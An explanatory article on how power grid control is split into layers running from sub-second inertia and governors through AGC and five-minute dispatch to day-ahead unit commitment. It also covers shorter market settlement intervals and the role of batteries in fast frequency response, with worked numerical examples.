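# How faster computation and markets merge the layers of power grid control, and what that means for human decisions and AI

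## How is grid control divided into layers, and who decides in each?

An electric power grid connects power plants to customers through a shared network of lines. The lines store almost no energy, so the plants (and, lately, batteries) must always supply as much power as customers are using. Demand changes with the weather and the time of day, plants break down, and lines fail. System operators must therefore adjust generation minute by minute to avoid frequent and severe outages, as Hirst explained in *Real-Time Balancing Operations and Markets* (2001), a primer on American grid operations.

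Operators divide grid control into layers. Each layer is a control or decision process that runs at its own speed, taking targets from a slower layer and passing targets to a faster one. The fastest layers act within a fraction of a second, while the slowest take years, and people have traditionally made their decisions in the slower ones. Batteries, faster computers and shorter market intervals are now merging some of the layers. Whether this moves decisions from people to machines depends partly on which decisions people were making.

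### Why frequency shows a mismatch

Grids run mostly on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The number of cycles per second is the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Conventional generators across a region spin in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference text from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, likens each region to a single large machine. When customers draw more power than the plants feed in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up.

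Frequency thus tracks the balance continuously, and any power plant can measure it on the spot, without a message from a control center. Engineers use it as the control signal for this reason, according to course notes from Iowa State University. According to the same notes, it should stay close to its nominal value because steam-turbine blades can wear out early or fail when they run off their design speed, many motors change speed with the grid, and some protective relays act on frequency. In most of the United States, relays start disconnecting customers at 59.5 Hz, less than 1% below normal.

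### What happens when a generator fails

*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes a grid where thirty identical 1,000-megawatt (MW) plants together meet a demand of 30,000 MW, about the average demand of Florida. If one plant fails, customers still draw 30,000 MW, so each of the other 29 plants has to deliver an extra 34 MW. At first, each plant can get that power only from the energy of its own generator's rotation.

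Inertia is the energy in these spinning machines, and it rises with the square of their speed. The 29 units hold about 115 gigawatt-seconds, and the shortfall drains one gigawatt-second every second. After one second, the stored energy has fallen by a little under 1% and the speed by a little under 0.5%, which puts frequency at roughly 59.7 Hz. After about two seconds, frequency reaches 59.5 Hz and the relays begin cutting customers off. Motors draw less power as they slow, which extends this time to about 2.2 seconds. A loss of 2,000 MW would leave about one second, and a loss of 500 MW more than six.

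Nobody commands this inertial response, and a plant's operator cannot change it while the unit is synchronized with the grid. A 1,000 MW generator contributes the same inertia whether it is producing 600 MW or 1,000 MW.

Primary control has to act before the time runs out. It relies mainly on the governor, a device on each generator that senses a fall in speed and opens a valve to let in more steam or water. The governor adds power in proportion to the drop in frequency, provided the generator was running below its maximum. Because this extra power lasts only while frequency is below normal, governors can stop the fall and hold frequency steady at a lower value, but they cannot bring it back to 60 Hz. In one event charted by NERC, the western grid, which is much bigger than the 30-plant example, lost a large generator, and frequency reached its lowest point after about ten seconds.

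By then governors everywhere in the region have raised their output, including those of neighboring operators who lost nothing. Power is flowing between areas in amounts that nobody scheduled. Secondary control, or automatic generation control (AGC), repairs both errors. It is a central program in each operator's area, and it works from a single number, the area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections, the formula is:

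ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

*B*, the frequency bias, is the amount of power the area is expected to contribute to the region when frequency moves by 0.1 Hz, written by convention as a negative number. In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz is scheduled to import 300 MW but is importing 310 MW, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW and the second adds 5 MW, so the ACE is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is slightly high, because it is importing 10 MW above schedule and the high frequency justifies only 5 MW of that. If an area's bias matches its real governor response, the loss of a plant in a neighboring area leaves its ACE unchanged, and the neighbor replaces the lost power.

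AGC collects data every two to six seconds and keeps adding to its correction until the error is gone. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes each generator's instruction as the sum of its scheduled output, which comes from the slower dispatch calculation, and its share of the AGC correction. AGC raises or lowers the scheduled output without evaluating whether the schedule was a good one.

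The grid is now back in balance, but the units that AGC raised may be expensive to run, and they have less room to respond to the next disturbance. Economic dispatch corrects both problems. About every five minutes, in Hirst's account, a program forecasts demand for the next interval and picks the cheapest combination of outputs that the running units can reach in time. It also moves the units on AGC back to the middle of their range, so that they can go up or down again. The full version, which also respects the network's limits, is security-constrained economic dispatch (SCED). Over the following minutes and hours, operators rebuild the reserves that the failure used up.

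### The day before, and the years before

Dispatch can only use plants that are already running or that can start within minutes. Many plants take longer to start, so somebody has to choose a day ahead which ones to turn on. This choice, called unit commitment, is a harder calculation than dispatch. Its inputs include an hourly demand forecast, the lines that will be out for maintenance, and each unit's start-up cost, minimum running time and rate of change in output. The program searches for a cheap plan that would still work if any single generator or line failed. The calculation is so hard that the plan it finds is only approximately the cheapest.

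Hirst uses a 500 MW unit to show how deciding whether to start a unit differs from deciding how much it should generate. Starting the unit costs $12,500. If the owner expects prices of $24, $27, $32, $36, $26 and $23 per megawatt-hour over six hours, the unit would earn $84,000 and spend $65,900 on fuel, leaving a profit of $5,600 after the start-up cost. If the price in the two best hours were only $28, the unit would lose $400 and should stay off. Once it is running, the start-up cost has already been spent, and only the cost of the next megawatt-hour matters. If the price then drops to $21, an owner who wants to keep the unit on should reduce its output to 350 MW.

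Markets have differed in who makes the day-ahead choice. When Hirst wrote, PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, scheduled units centrally and guaranteed that those it picked would not lose money that day. In California, individual suppliers decided for themselves and bore the losses if they guessed wrong.

Companies make even slower decisions, choosing years ahead which plants to build and which long-term fuel contracts to sign. Those choices limit what any dispatcher can do on the day. Regulators and reliability bodies write the rules for the automatic layers. A draft standard from Texas RE, the reliability body for the Texas grid, would require the operator to calculate a rolling 12-month average of how well each generating unit performs primary control, which its governor carries out in seconds.

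| Layer | Time scale | What it settles | What it receives from slower layers | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | From the first instant, for several seconds | How fast frequency changes | The set of machines that are spinning | Physics |
| Primary control | Fractions of a second to about a minute | Each unit's immediate extra output | Scheduled output, spare capacity, governor settings | A machine at each plant |
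| Secondary control (AGC) | Tens of seconds to about ten minutes | Corrections that restore frequency and exchanges | Scheduled outputs and scheduled exchanges | A central machine; dispatchers can add manual adjustments |
| Economic dispatch and redispatch | About five minutes, with reserves taking up to hours | The output of each running unit | The list of units that are on or can start quickly | A computer calculates; dispatchers oversee and can intervene |
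| Unit commitment | A day ahead, with reruns during the day | Which units start and stop, and when | The plants that exist, planned outages, market rules | People, through forecasts, offers and rules, with a computer choosing among plans |
| Planning and rule-making | Months to years | What to build, and what the other layers must do | Law and public policy | People |

The boundaries between these time bands are approximate. NERC puts inertia at 0 to 12 seconds, primary control at 10 to 60 seconds and secondary control at 1 to 10 minutes, but in the same text it describes governors as acting within milliseconds to seconds. The scheme still works because each layer is much slower than the one beneath it and can operate as if the faster layer had already finished.

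### How the layers accumulated

No one designed this arrangement as a whole. The oldest piece is the governor. According to Dall'Anese and colleagues, Christiaan Huygens invented the fly-ball version in the 17th century, and James Watt adopted it for steam engines in the 18th, long before there were power stations. Two weights spin on a shaft. As the shaft speeds up they swing outward, and as it slows they swing inward, moving a lever that controls the valve.

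Governors kept machines running together, but for decades an operator had to bring frequency back to its proper value by hand. A system would designate one generator as the regulating unit, and the operator adjusted it to follow demand while governors shared out the rest of the load. *The Standardization of Frequencies in Power Systems by Automatic Control* (Nunley and Patterson, 1932), a master's thesis from Tennessee, describes operators who had to watch their instruments all the time and adjust the governors to match. Nunley and Patterson proposed a device to end this "constant vigil" and reported that none of the rival devices in development was yet practical enough to sell.

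Load dispatchers looked after the whole system. *Early Load Dispatch*, from Water and Power Associates, preserves an account by P. J. Vogel, a load dispatcher in Los Angeles in the 1930s. He described handling trouble and sending orders to all parts of the system to restore service quickly. Curves of the city's daily demand showed dispatchers when people ate, worked and slept.

Automatic generation control took over the work of monitoring and correcting frequency. Dall'Anese and colleagues credit it to the engineers Nathan Cohn and Robert Brandt, in the early to middle 20th century, and link its growth to the desire to connect neighboring systems. In the memorial tribute *Nathan Cohn*, Bloor calls Cohn a pioneer of control for interconnected power systems. A person could manage to hold frequency by adjusting one unit by hand. It is harder to hold frequency while also maintaining promised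 exchanges with several neighbors, but many units can share the task if a machine does the calculations.

Computed dispatch came next and developed slowly. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025), a history that draws on interviews with 41 engineers, reports that manufacturers offered digital programs for "economy loading", the older name for least-cost dispatch, by the mid-1950s. Small memories and long running times limited these programs. By 1965 computers were helping with load forecasts, generator costs, the economic division of load and the regulation of frequency. Two events then sped up the move to digital control. The blackout of November 1965 cut off some 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, and utilities responded by turning to digital control centers. In 1967 William Tinney, at the Bonneville Power Administration, published a method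 that skips the zeros that make up most of the large matrices in grid calculations. This made the calculations practical on the computers of the day. The shift from analog to digital machines was complete by the mid-1980s.

### People never held the fastest layer

Machines have taken over some of people's work in the layers that run over tens of seconds or longer. Operators used to restore frequency by hand, and AGC now does it. Dispatchers used to divide the load among plants using charts, slide rules and experience, and a program now does most of that.

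People never controlled the grid's response in the first second after a fault. In the 30-plant example, the grid has about two seconds before customers lose power, which is too little time for a dispatcher to read an alarm, work out what has failed and telephone a plant. Earlier grids were smaller and had less inertia relative to their largest unit, so they would generally have left even less time. The governor is older than the grid, so it did not replace a human controller of the grid. Nunley and Patterson's operators intervened by adjusting the governors, which then made the fast corrections. Dall'Anese and colleagues note that early stations needed a great deal of manual attention, but people cannot have responded at sub-second speed. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) reflects the same division. It describes secondary control as "either manual or automated",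 and primary control as an immediate response from local devices, with no manual version.

People influence the grid's automatic response in advance. They choose the governor settings and the frequency at which relays cut off customers. Through unit commitment, they also choose which heavy machines will be spinning tomorrow, and so how much inertia there will be. No person makes decisions in the first second, so a battery that reacts then may change a great deal about the grid, but it cannot take a decision away from anyone.

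### Three changes under one name

Talk of layers merging or collapsing covers three different changes, and they bear on human decisions in different ways.

One change is that faster equipment takes over a slower layer's task. Batteries, solar plants and modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that don't have to wait for a valve to move. Denholm and colleagues point out that inverters can respond to a fall in frequency many times faster than mechanical plants, and that a grid with such fast frequency response needs less inertia. The battery does the governor's job at a moment when previously only inertia was acting. Here the task passes from one automatic device to another, but in higher layers, where dispatchers issue instructions themselves, the same kind of change could take decisions away from people.

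Layers can also merge when one calculation replaces two. Today dispatch sets each unit's scheduled output, and AGC adds a correction until the next schedule arrives. Dall'Anese and colleagues discuss controllers that would update the schedule inside the feedback loop, using live measurements, costs and network limits. They call this kind of coordination across layers time-scale compression, and present it as a research direction alongside the more cautious one of fitting new equipment into the existing layers. Merging the two calculations would remove the handover between them, where a dispatcher can now look at a schedule before the plants receive it.

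The third change, shorter intervals, makes the same layer run more often without changing the equipment or the number of distinct calculations. Hirst already considered hourly energy markets too slow to keep a grid reliable, and described operators balancing in steps of five or ten minutes. Five minutes is within the one-to-ten-minute range NERC gives for secondary control, so dispatch and AGC now overlap in time but remain separate programs. With five-minute dispatch, the person in the control room gets 288 dispatch solutions a day instead of 24 hourly schedules.

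## How did dispatch move from hourly schedules to five-minute instructions?

The five-minute dispatch that Hirst described was already typical of American utilities in 2001, but power exchanges and payments used longer intervals. Neighboring operators usually changed how much power they traded only on the hour, and three of the four US market operators at the time paid power plants based on hourly averages. Most of the later reforms shortened the interval for exchanges or payments to match the dispatch calculation.

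### Hourly exchanges between areas

The western grid covers 14 US states, two Canadian provinces and part of Mexico. *Balancing Authority Cooperation Concepts to Reduce Variable Generation Integration Costs* (Hunsaker, Samaan and colleagues, 2013) counted 37 operators there, each balancing its own area. When two of them traded power, they normally agreed on one amount for the whole hour. The change to a new amount at the top of the next hour took 20 minutes in the West and 10 in the East, according to Hirst.

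Hourly schedules made plants adjust their output more than necessary, because demand changes gradually. In one of Hirst's examples, an import rises from 100 to 200 MW between one hour and the next, while the demand it serves climbs gradually throughout. Late in the first hour, the importing area's own plants have to generate more and more. Then the import rises to its new level within ten minutes, and the operator has to cut the plants' output quickly. Over the next 25 minutes, their output rises again.

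Wind power added to the difficulty. If a wind farm sold its output to a distant city, the operator in the wind farm's area normally had to balance that output and charged the owner for doing so. Until 2012, federal rules gave the owner no right to correct the schedule within the hour, even when the wind had obviously dropped.

Plants inside each area made up for whatever the hourly schedule missed. AGC corrected the error from moment to moment, using spare capacity that operators held back. The US Energy Information Administration's *California's subhourly wholesale electricity market opens to systems outside its footprint* (2014) links the extra reserves in the West to infrequent dispatch and to higher power prices. It describes western plants outside California as typically dispatched every hour, which is hard to reconcile with Hirst's account of utilities that dispatched every five minutes.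 Practice probably varied among utilities, but both accounts describe exchanges as mostly hourly.

### What a shorter interval removes

Suppose demand rises steadily by 600 MW over an hour, and the operator knows this in advance. If the schedule is a flat hourly block, the plants run at the hour's average. They produce 300 MW too much at the start of the hour and 300 MW too little at the end. With flat five-minute blocks, demand rises by only 50 MW within each block, so the error never exceeds 25 MW. For a steady rise:

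largest error = rate of rise × length of interval ÷ 2

A 15-minute block would leave a mismatch of up to 75 MW. Shorter blocks also reduce the mismatch in energy. The hourly block produces a surplus of 75 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the first half-hour and an equal deficit in the second. With five-minute blocks, the surpluses over the hour total 6.25 MWh, as do the deficits. AGC and the reserves have to cover the remaining mismatch, so a shorter dispatch interval moves some of the work from secondary control to dispatch.

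The example overstates the benefit of short intervals because real plants don't jump from one block to the next. Plants that ramped in a straight line between hourly targets could follow this rise without error. Shorter intervals still help because real demand doesn't change in a straight line within the hour, and wind can fall and recover. An operator also knows more about the wind when setting a target five minutes ahead than an hour ahead.

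### One run of the dispatch program

A run of SCED, the full dispatch calculation, starts from the present state of the grid. The program needs each running unit's output, its upper and lower limits, and how fast it can move. It also needs the scheduled exchanges, the condition of the network, and a forecast of demand, wind and solar power for the next interval. For costs, a utility uses its own fuel bills, while a market operator uses the prices that plant owners offer. Hirst gives the usual form of a fuel-cost curve, where *P* is the unit's output in megawatts:

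cost per hour = *a* + *bP* + *cP*²

Here *a* is the cost of keeping the unit on with no output, and *b* and *c* describe how fuel use grows. One more megawatt-hour then costs *b* + 2*cP*, which rises with output. The program looks for the set of outputs with the lowest total cost that meets these conditions:

- Total generation equals forecast demand plus net exports and losses.
- Every unit stays between its minimum and maximum output.
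- No unit moves further than it can in five minutes.
- No line exceeds its limit, either now or after the sudden loss of any one line or generator.

If only the first condition mattered, total cost would be lowest when every unit's next megawatt-hour cost the same. If those costs differed, shifting a little output from a more expensive unit to a cheaper one would save money. The other conditions keep some units from running at that point.

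Network limits take the most checking. In the simulation software that Hunsaker and colleagues used, one part finds a low-cost dispatch and another calculates the resulting line flows using a simplified network model. The second part can also test what would happen if equipment failed. If a line would overload, the second part sends that limit back and the first recalculates the dispatch. The two repeat this until no violations remain.

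The results are a target for each unit and a price for each location, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. When a line is full, no more cheap power can cross it, so the prices on the two sides differ.

Prices can also change when demand does not. Hirst supposes that an operator needs an extra 100 MW for several five-minute intervals. A slow unit offers power at $26 per MWh but can raise its output by only 40 MW per interval. A fast unit offers it at $28. In the first interval, the program takes 40 MW from the slow unit and 60 MW from the fast one. In the second, it takes 80 MW from the slow unit and 20 MW from the fast one, and in the third, the slow unit supplies all 100 MW. The price is $28 in the first two intervals because the fast unit would supply the next megawatt-hour, and it falls to $26 in the third because the slow unit would.

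Some programs also look several intervals ahead. A program that considers only the next five minutes has small forecast errors, but it can't schedule a plant that needs half an hour to respond. Looking an hour ahead lets it use slower plants, but the forecasts are less accurate. Many programs choose reserves in the same calculation, which repeats every five minutes. A dispatcher may have to approve the solution before it is sent to the plants.

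### Faster exchanges between areas

In June 2012, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US interstate transmission and wholesale markets, issued *Integration of Variable Energy Resources*, known as Order 764. The order required transmission providers to let customers revise their schedules every 15 minutes instead of hourly. It also required new wind and solar plants to supply weather and outage data where operators needed it for forecasting. FERC reasoned that the old practices dated from a time when operators could schedule almost all generation precisely and only demand varied much within the hour. Customers could choose whether to use the 15-minute option, and the order did not require anyone to dispatch plants more often.

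The western imbalance market moved dispatch from hourly schedules to five-minute instructions. On November 1, 2014, California's grid operator, CAISO, began dispatching participating plants in the territory of PacifiCorp, a utility that serves several western states. Under the plan EIA described, CAISO would schedule these plants every 15 minutes and dispatch them every five, which would be the first time CAISO had dispatched generation outside its own area. PacifiCorp kept its other duties, including responsibility for reliability.

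POWER's *Minutes Matter in the Energy Imbalance Market* describes the change at another utility, Arizona Public Service, which joined the market in October 2016. Before then, the company traded by the hour and could make up for one unit's shortfall by moving another. In the new market, a unit that delivers 245 MW against a target of 250 MW costs the company money. At first, the operators had little more than a set of tables and one graph, and the power traders or balancing staff noticed misses and notified the plant. The company later installed software to track 40 units against their targets. Its staff still set the operating limits they give the market. Within those limits, a calculation now sets the output every five minutes, and people check that the plants follow it.

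### Hourly pay for five-minute work

In a power market, the operator sends plants new targets every dispatch interval, computes a new price every pricing interval, and measures and pays for energy over each settlement interval. For years, these intervals differed in some markets. FERC's *Settlement Intervals and Shortage Pricing in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2016) compared six American operators, all of which dispatched every five minutes. California, New York and SPP, which runs the grid in the central plains, also settled every five minutes. New England, PJM and MISO, the Midwestern operator, averaged their prices over the hour.

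Settling on hourly average prices can reward a generator for ignoring its instructions. Hirst divides an hour into six ten-minute intervals with prices of $24, $30, $32, $32, $32 and $18 per MWh. A generator's running cost for the next megawatt-hour rises from $20 at its minimum of 50 MW to $28 at its maximum of 150 MW. When the price drops to $18, the grid needs less power and the generator should fall to 50 MW. If the market settles every interval, the owner earns $617 for the hour by following the prices and only $500 by ignoring them. If it settles on the hourly average of about $30, the owner does better to stay at full output and earn $761. The extra energy in the last ten minutes costs about $24 per MWh to make and is worth $18, but the owner gets about $30 for it.

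Owners could also make their plants appear less flexible by offering a narrower range of output or a slower rate of change, which left the dispatch program with fewer choices, however often it ran. Potomac Economics, a firm that monitors electricity markets, told FERC that hourly settlement encouraged such offers. New England's operator, ISO-NE, acknowledged that its hourly settlement tended to underpay flexible plants and storage, which respond fastest when supply is tight.

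Order 825, which FERC issued in June 2016, required each operator to settle real-time energy over the same interval it used for dispatch. The rule covers suppliers, including customers paid to cut their demand. It does not cover ordinary demand (FERC, 2016), though operators may settle that every five minutes too. Changing the payment systems at PJM took more than 60 employees and several years.

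Australia's national market had a similar mismatch, dispatching every five minutes but settling every 30. According to AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Five Minute Settlement) Rule 2017* (2017), a decision by the commission that writes the market's rules, the designers accepted this in the 1990s because meters and data processing were limited. If the price spiked in the first five minutes of a half-hour, a plant that started in the last five, 25 minutes after the grid had needed it, still earned the half-hour's average price. Generators could also influence the average by withdrawing capacity late in the half-hour. Sun Metals, an industrial company, asked for five-minute settlement in December 2015. AEMC set a start date of July 2021, and the market operator, AEMO, made the switch that October.

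Some markets still dispatch and settle on different intervals. Texas, which is outside FERC's authority, settles every 15 minutes, according to the software vendor PCI Energy Solutions. New Zealand dispatches five minutes ahead but settles in 30-minute periods, according to its market regulator, the Electricity Authority.

| Market | Settlement before | Settlement after | Date of change | Source for the change or current interval |
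|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Hourly | 10 minutes, and 5 minutes by 2016 | September 2000 | Hirst; FERC |
| New England | Hourly | 5 minutes | March 1, 2017 | PCI Energy Solutions |
| PJM | Hourly | 5 minutes | April 1, 2018 | PJM |
| Australia (national market) | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | October 1, 2021 | AEMO |
| Texas | 15 minutes | No change | – | PCI Energy Solutions |
| New Zealand | 30 minutes | No change | – | Electricity Authority |

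Europe's 2025 reform changed a different layer, the day-ahead schedule, and did not make dispatch instructions more frequent. The shared day-ahead auction, in which power exchanges match offers across borders, began trading in 15-minute products on September 30, 2025, for delivery the next day, as SDAC (2025) announced. Traders can now plan a day as 96 quarter-hours. The exchanges and grid operators had planned to start on June 11. In NEMOs' *Commitment to Timely Implementation of 15-Minute Market Time Unit* (2025), several of the exchanges insisted that they were ready and rejected another exchange's public doubts about the project's robustness, but the start still slipped by more than three months.

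### How much money shorter intervals save

California's grid operator, CAISO, estimated in 2000 that moving from hourly to ten-minute settlement would save almost $200 million a year through cheaper regulation, better compliance with instructions and more efficient prices. It later reported that the western imbalance market had produced $919.69 million in benefits from its launch through April 2020. Both figures come from the organization running the market. The second doesn't subtract the costs of taking part, and it includes the benefits of sharing plants over a larger area as well as those of faster dispatch.

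Hunsaker and colleagues used a model of the western grid in 2020 to try to isolate the effect of how often areas can change their exchanges with each other. Wind and solar supplied 11% of energy in two of their scenarios and 27% in a third. They ran each scenario twice. In the hourly run, the model fixed exchanges an hour ahead and allowed only small departures from them. In the other, it could reset them every ten minutes.

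In *How Important is Sub-Hourly Modeling in Renewable Integration Studies*, Brinkman and Denholm (2012) also modeled the western grid but changed only the time step of the real-time dispatch calculation. They found almost no difference between hourly and five-minute runs.

| Study and scenario | Wind and solar share | Annual cost, hourly run | Annual cost, faster run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
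| Hunsaker and colleagues, first scenario | 11% | $20.49 billion | $19.74 billion | −$755 million |
| Hunsaker and colleagues, second scenario | 11% | $19.59 billion | $19.24 billion | −$349 million |
| Hunsaker and colleagues, high wind and solar | 27% | $17.77 billion | $16.72 billion | −$1,054 million |
| Brinkman and Denholm, reference | 11% | $15.12 billion | $15.13 billion | About +$10 million |
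| Brinkman and Denholm, high wind and solar | 33% | $11.03 billion | $11.02 billion | About −$10 million |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Brinkman and Denholm were testing whether researchers could trust hourly models, and they stressed that they were not comparing scheduling practices. They kept reserve requirements the same in both runs, so their comparison could not show savings from holding fewer reserves, which is one of the main reasons for shortening the interval. Their five-minute runs did show problems that hourly averages hide. Unmet reserves nearly doubled in the high scenario, from 138 to 263 MWh, though the total requirement was about 40 million MWh. Prices at some locations sometimes changed a lot.

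The savings in the other study came from letting areas adjust their power exchanges within the hour. With 27% wind and solar, ten-minute exchanges cut wasted wind and solar energy in the model from 33.5 to 12.6 million MWh, because an area with too much wind power could send the surplus to a neighbor. The two studies suggest that a shorter interval helps most where it lets areas change trades that would otherwise be fixed, and much less where one operator can already adjust all the plants.

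The size of those savings is still uncertain. The two scenarios with 11% wind and solar differ mainly in modeling choices, such as how many areas to represent and what fee to put on trades between them, yet one saving is more than twice the other. Hunsaker and colleagues also warned that the model left out many contracts and shared plants that already made hourly operation more flexible, which would inflate the benefit. They did not count the cost of making the change. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 2% in the first scenario, where coal plants replaced some gas generation, but fell by 4% with more wind and solar on the grid.

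Australia adopted five-minute settlement without a formal cost-benefit model. AEMC judged that such a model would need too many assumptions to be useful, and argued that a fall of $0.50 per MWh in average wholesale prices would save nearly $100 million a year. That calculation estimates the savings from a price cut but does not show that five-minute settlement would cause one. After the change, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) pointed to obstacles that a shorter interval could not remove. The three largest companies supplied about 80% of generation, and aging coal plants would need upgrades to compete when demand fluctuated.

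### Computers, weather and money

Utilities were already using five-minute dispatch by 2001, so computing speed did not hold it back in this period. A control room only has to solve the next few intervals. Computing speed matters more for long simulations, and Brinkman and Denholm's five-minute runs took about twelve times as long as their hourly ones. Better computers and meters mattered more for settlement, which needs data from every participant for every interval. They made shorter settlement intervals possible but were not enough to bring them about. New Zealand still settles every 30 minutes, and in Australia the technical limits had gone before the rule changed.

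Wind and solar power were the strongest reason for faster exchanges. FERC based Order 764 on them, and the modeled savings were largest where wind and solar were most abundant. They explain less of the change in payment rules. California shortened its settlement interval in 2000 because generators could satisfy an instruction at any time in the hour, so they had little reason to respond when the grid needed them. FERC gave much the same reason 16 years later. Growing variability made late responses more costly, but plants responded late because the payment rule made it profitable.

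### What still runs by the hour or the day

Unit commitment remains a day-ahead decision, usually based on hourly forecasts. Europe's day-ahead auction still sets the next day's trades, and some traders can keep using longer blocks. Italy's exchange, GME, announced in *Electricity Market* (2025) that it was adding 15-minute and 30-minute products alongside its existing 60-minute ones.

Australia kept 30-minute intervals for studies of whether supply will be adequate in the coming days and months. Many older meters there could not record five-minute data when the new rule began, so AEMO estimates how the electricity use they recorded was spread over each interval.

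## What do batteries change in the first second after a fault?

Even five-minute dispatch is much too slow to help when a large power plant fails. Inertia and primary control have to keep frequency within limits during the first seconds, and batteries now help with this.

### How fast frequency falls

At first, the lost power comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, and a 1% fall in their speed releases about 2% of that energy. This gives the rate at which frequency starts to fall:

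rate of fall = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1 gigawatt (GW) of generation. If its machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds, frequency starts to fall by 0.125 Hz per second. If they store only 100, it falls by 0.25 Hz per second. With no response, frequency would take about four seconds to fall by 0.5 Hz in the first case and two in the second.

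Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses the same relationship to decide how much inertia the grid needs. Some small generators have relays that disconnect them when frequency changes quickly, because a rapid change can mean that they have been cut off from the main grid. If the relays trip by mistake during a fault, the grid loses even more power. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) therefore aims to keep the rate of change within 0.5 Hz per second after a loss of 1,800 MW, which requires 90 gigawatt-seconds of inertia. The failed unit's own inertia, about 12 gigawatt-seconds, would be lost too, so the grid needs 102 before the fault.

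Inertia slows the fall but does not replace the lost power. Singh, Venkatramanan and Dhople (2022), in *Towards Optimal Primary- and Secondary-control Design for Networks with Generators and Inverters*, work out where frequency settles in a simple model with primary control only:

settled fall = lost power ÷ (*D* + *R*)

Here *D* is how much demand drops for each hertz that frequency falls, and *R* is how much power the generators and batteries add per hertz. If the two total 2.5 GW per hertz, a loss of 1 GW leaves frequency 0.4 Hz below normal, however much inertia the grid has.

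Inertia affects how far frequency falls before replacement power matches the loss. Suppose that power starts after a delay and then rises steadily. The full shortfall lasts until the response starts, and on average half of it remains while the response builds up. Frequency therefore falls by its initial rate of fall multiplied by the average of the response's start and finish times. A governor and turbine might plausibly start responding after two seconds and finish after ten. Britain's fastest battery service must start within half a second and reach full response within one second.

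| Stored energy | Initial rate of fall | Lowest frequency, response from 2 to 10 seconds | Lowest frequency, response from 0.5 to 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 gigawatt-seconds | 0.125 Hz per second | 49.25 Hz | 49.91 Hz |
| 100 gigawatt-seconds | 0.25 Hz per second | 48.50 Hz | 49.81 Hz |

British relays start cutting off customers at 48.8 Hz. In this example, the slower response only just keeps the frequency above that level with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and fails to with 100, while the faster one succeeds in both cases. The calculation overstates how much batteries help, because British ones add power in proportion to the fall in frequency and only reach full output at 49.5 Hz. It also leaves out the drop in demand as motors slow down.

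### From measurement to power

In the usual arrangement, a battery's controller measures frequency, calculates how much power to add and adjusts the output of the inverter.

Measuring frequency takes time because one cycle at 50 Hz lasts 20 milliseconds, and a battery that relied on a single cycle could mistake electrical noise for a real change. British rules limit how long a battery can take to respond but do not specify how to measure frequency. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026), some methods may add lag or noise, and NESO is working on a standard.

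The calculation follows a fixed curve, which the *Dynamic Containment Guidance Document* (2021) from National Grid ESO, now NESO, gives for Britain's main post-fault service. A battery does nothing while frequency is within 0.015 Hz of normal. It delivers 5% of its contracted power when frequency is 0.2 Hz from normal and all of it at 0.5 Hz, and output changes linearly between these points. A battery with a 50 MW contract would add 2.5 MW at 49.8 Hz, about 18 MW at 49.7 Hz and 50 MW at 49.5 Hz. The battery thus reserves most of its power for large disturbances, while other services handle everyday ones.

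The inverter can then change its output almost immediately.

These steps describe a grid-following inverter, which tracks the voltage wave that other equipment produces and feeds in current in step with it, so it needs an existing wave to work. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, much as a spinning generator does, as Dall'Anese and colleagues explain. When a plant fails and the rest of the grid slows, the grid's wave begins to lag behind the inverter's. This lag immediately draws extra power from the inverter, without its controller first having to detect a fall in frequency. In the common design, the controller lowers the frequency of the inverter's wave as its output rises, which keeps the inverter in step with the other machines and shares the load among them.

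Grid-forming inverters still have strict current limits, which cap the power they can deliver in an emergency. Britain recently connected its first grid-forming battery under a program that NESO credits with replacing services that used to depend on gas plants.

Could batteries replace inertia entirely? Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent review for the British energy regulator, Ofgem, argued that inertia is useful but not essential. Any store of energy will do if it is big enough and the grid can draw on it quickly enough. Bell nevertheless described several ways in which an ordinary battery differs from a spinning machine:

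- The machine responds without measurement or control, as long as it stays in step with the grid. The battery depends on both.
- Frequency falls faster at first on a grid with less inertia, because the battery has to detect the change. This does no harm if the response arrives soon enough and the faster fall doesn't trip other generators.
- The machine still has energy to give when frequency is very low, although British generators may disconnect below 47 Hz. An empty battery can give nothing until it recharges.

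A big machine can also increase the need for inertia. Britain now plans for a larger loss of generation because of the units at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction. Those units will add inertia, but the grid will also have to survive losing one of them.

### Paying for speed

The 100 MW Hornsdale battery in South Australia, later expanded to 150 MW, made grid batteries famous. In December 2017, soon after it opened, a coal unit in neighboring Victoria failed and the grid lost about 560 MW of generation. Hornsdale responded within seconds but added only about 7 MW, so it can't have done much to stabilize the grid. At the time, Australia's fastest frequency market was for responses within six seconds, and batteries got no separate payment for responding faster. A one-second market opened in October 2023.

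Texas buys fast frequency response as part of a larger reserve product. Providers must deliver their full response within a quarter of a second after frequency falls to 59.85 Hz. Electricity customers can also respond quickly without a battery. Denholm and colleagues describe industrial customers in Texas whose relays can disconnect them within about half a second, which helps the grid as much as adding the same amount of generation.

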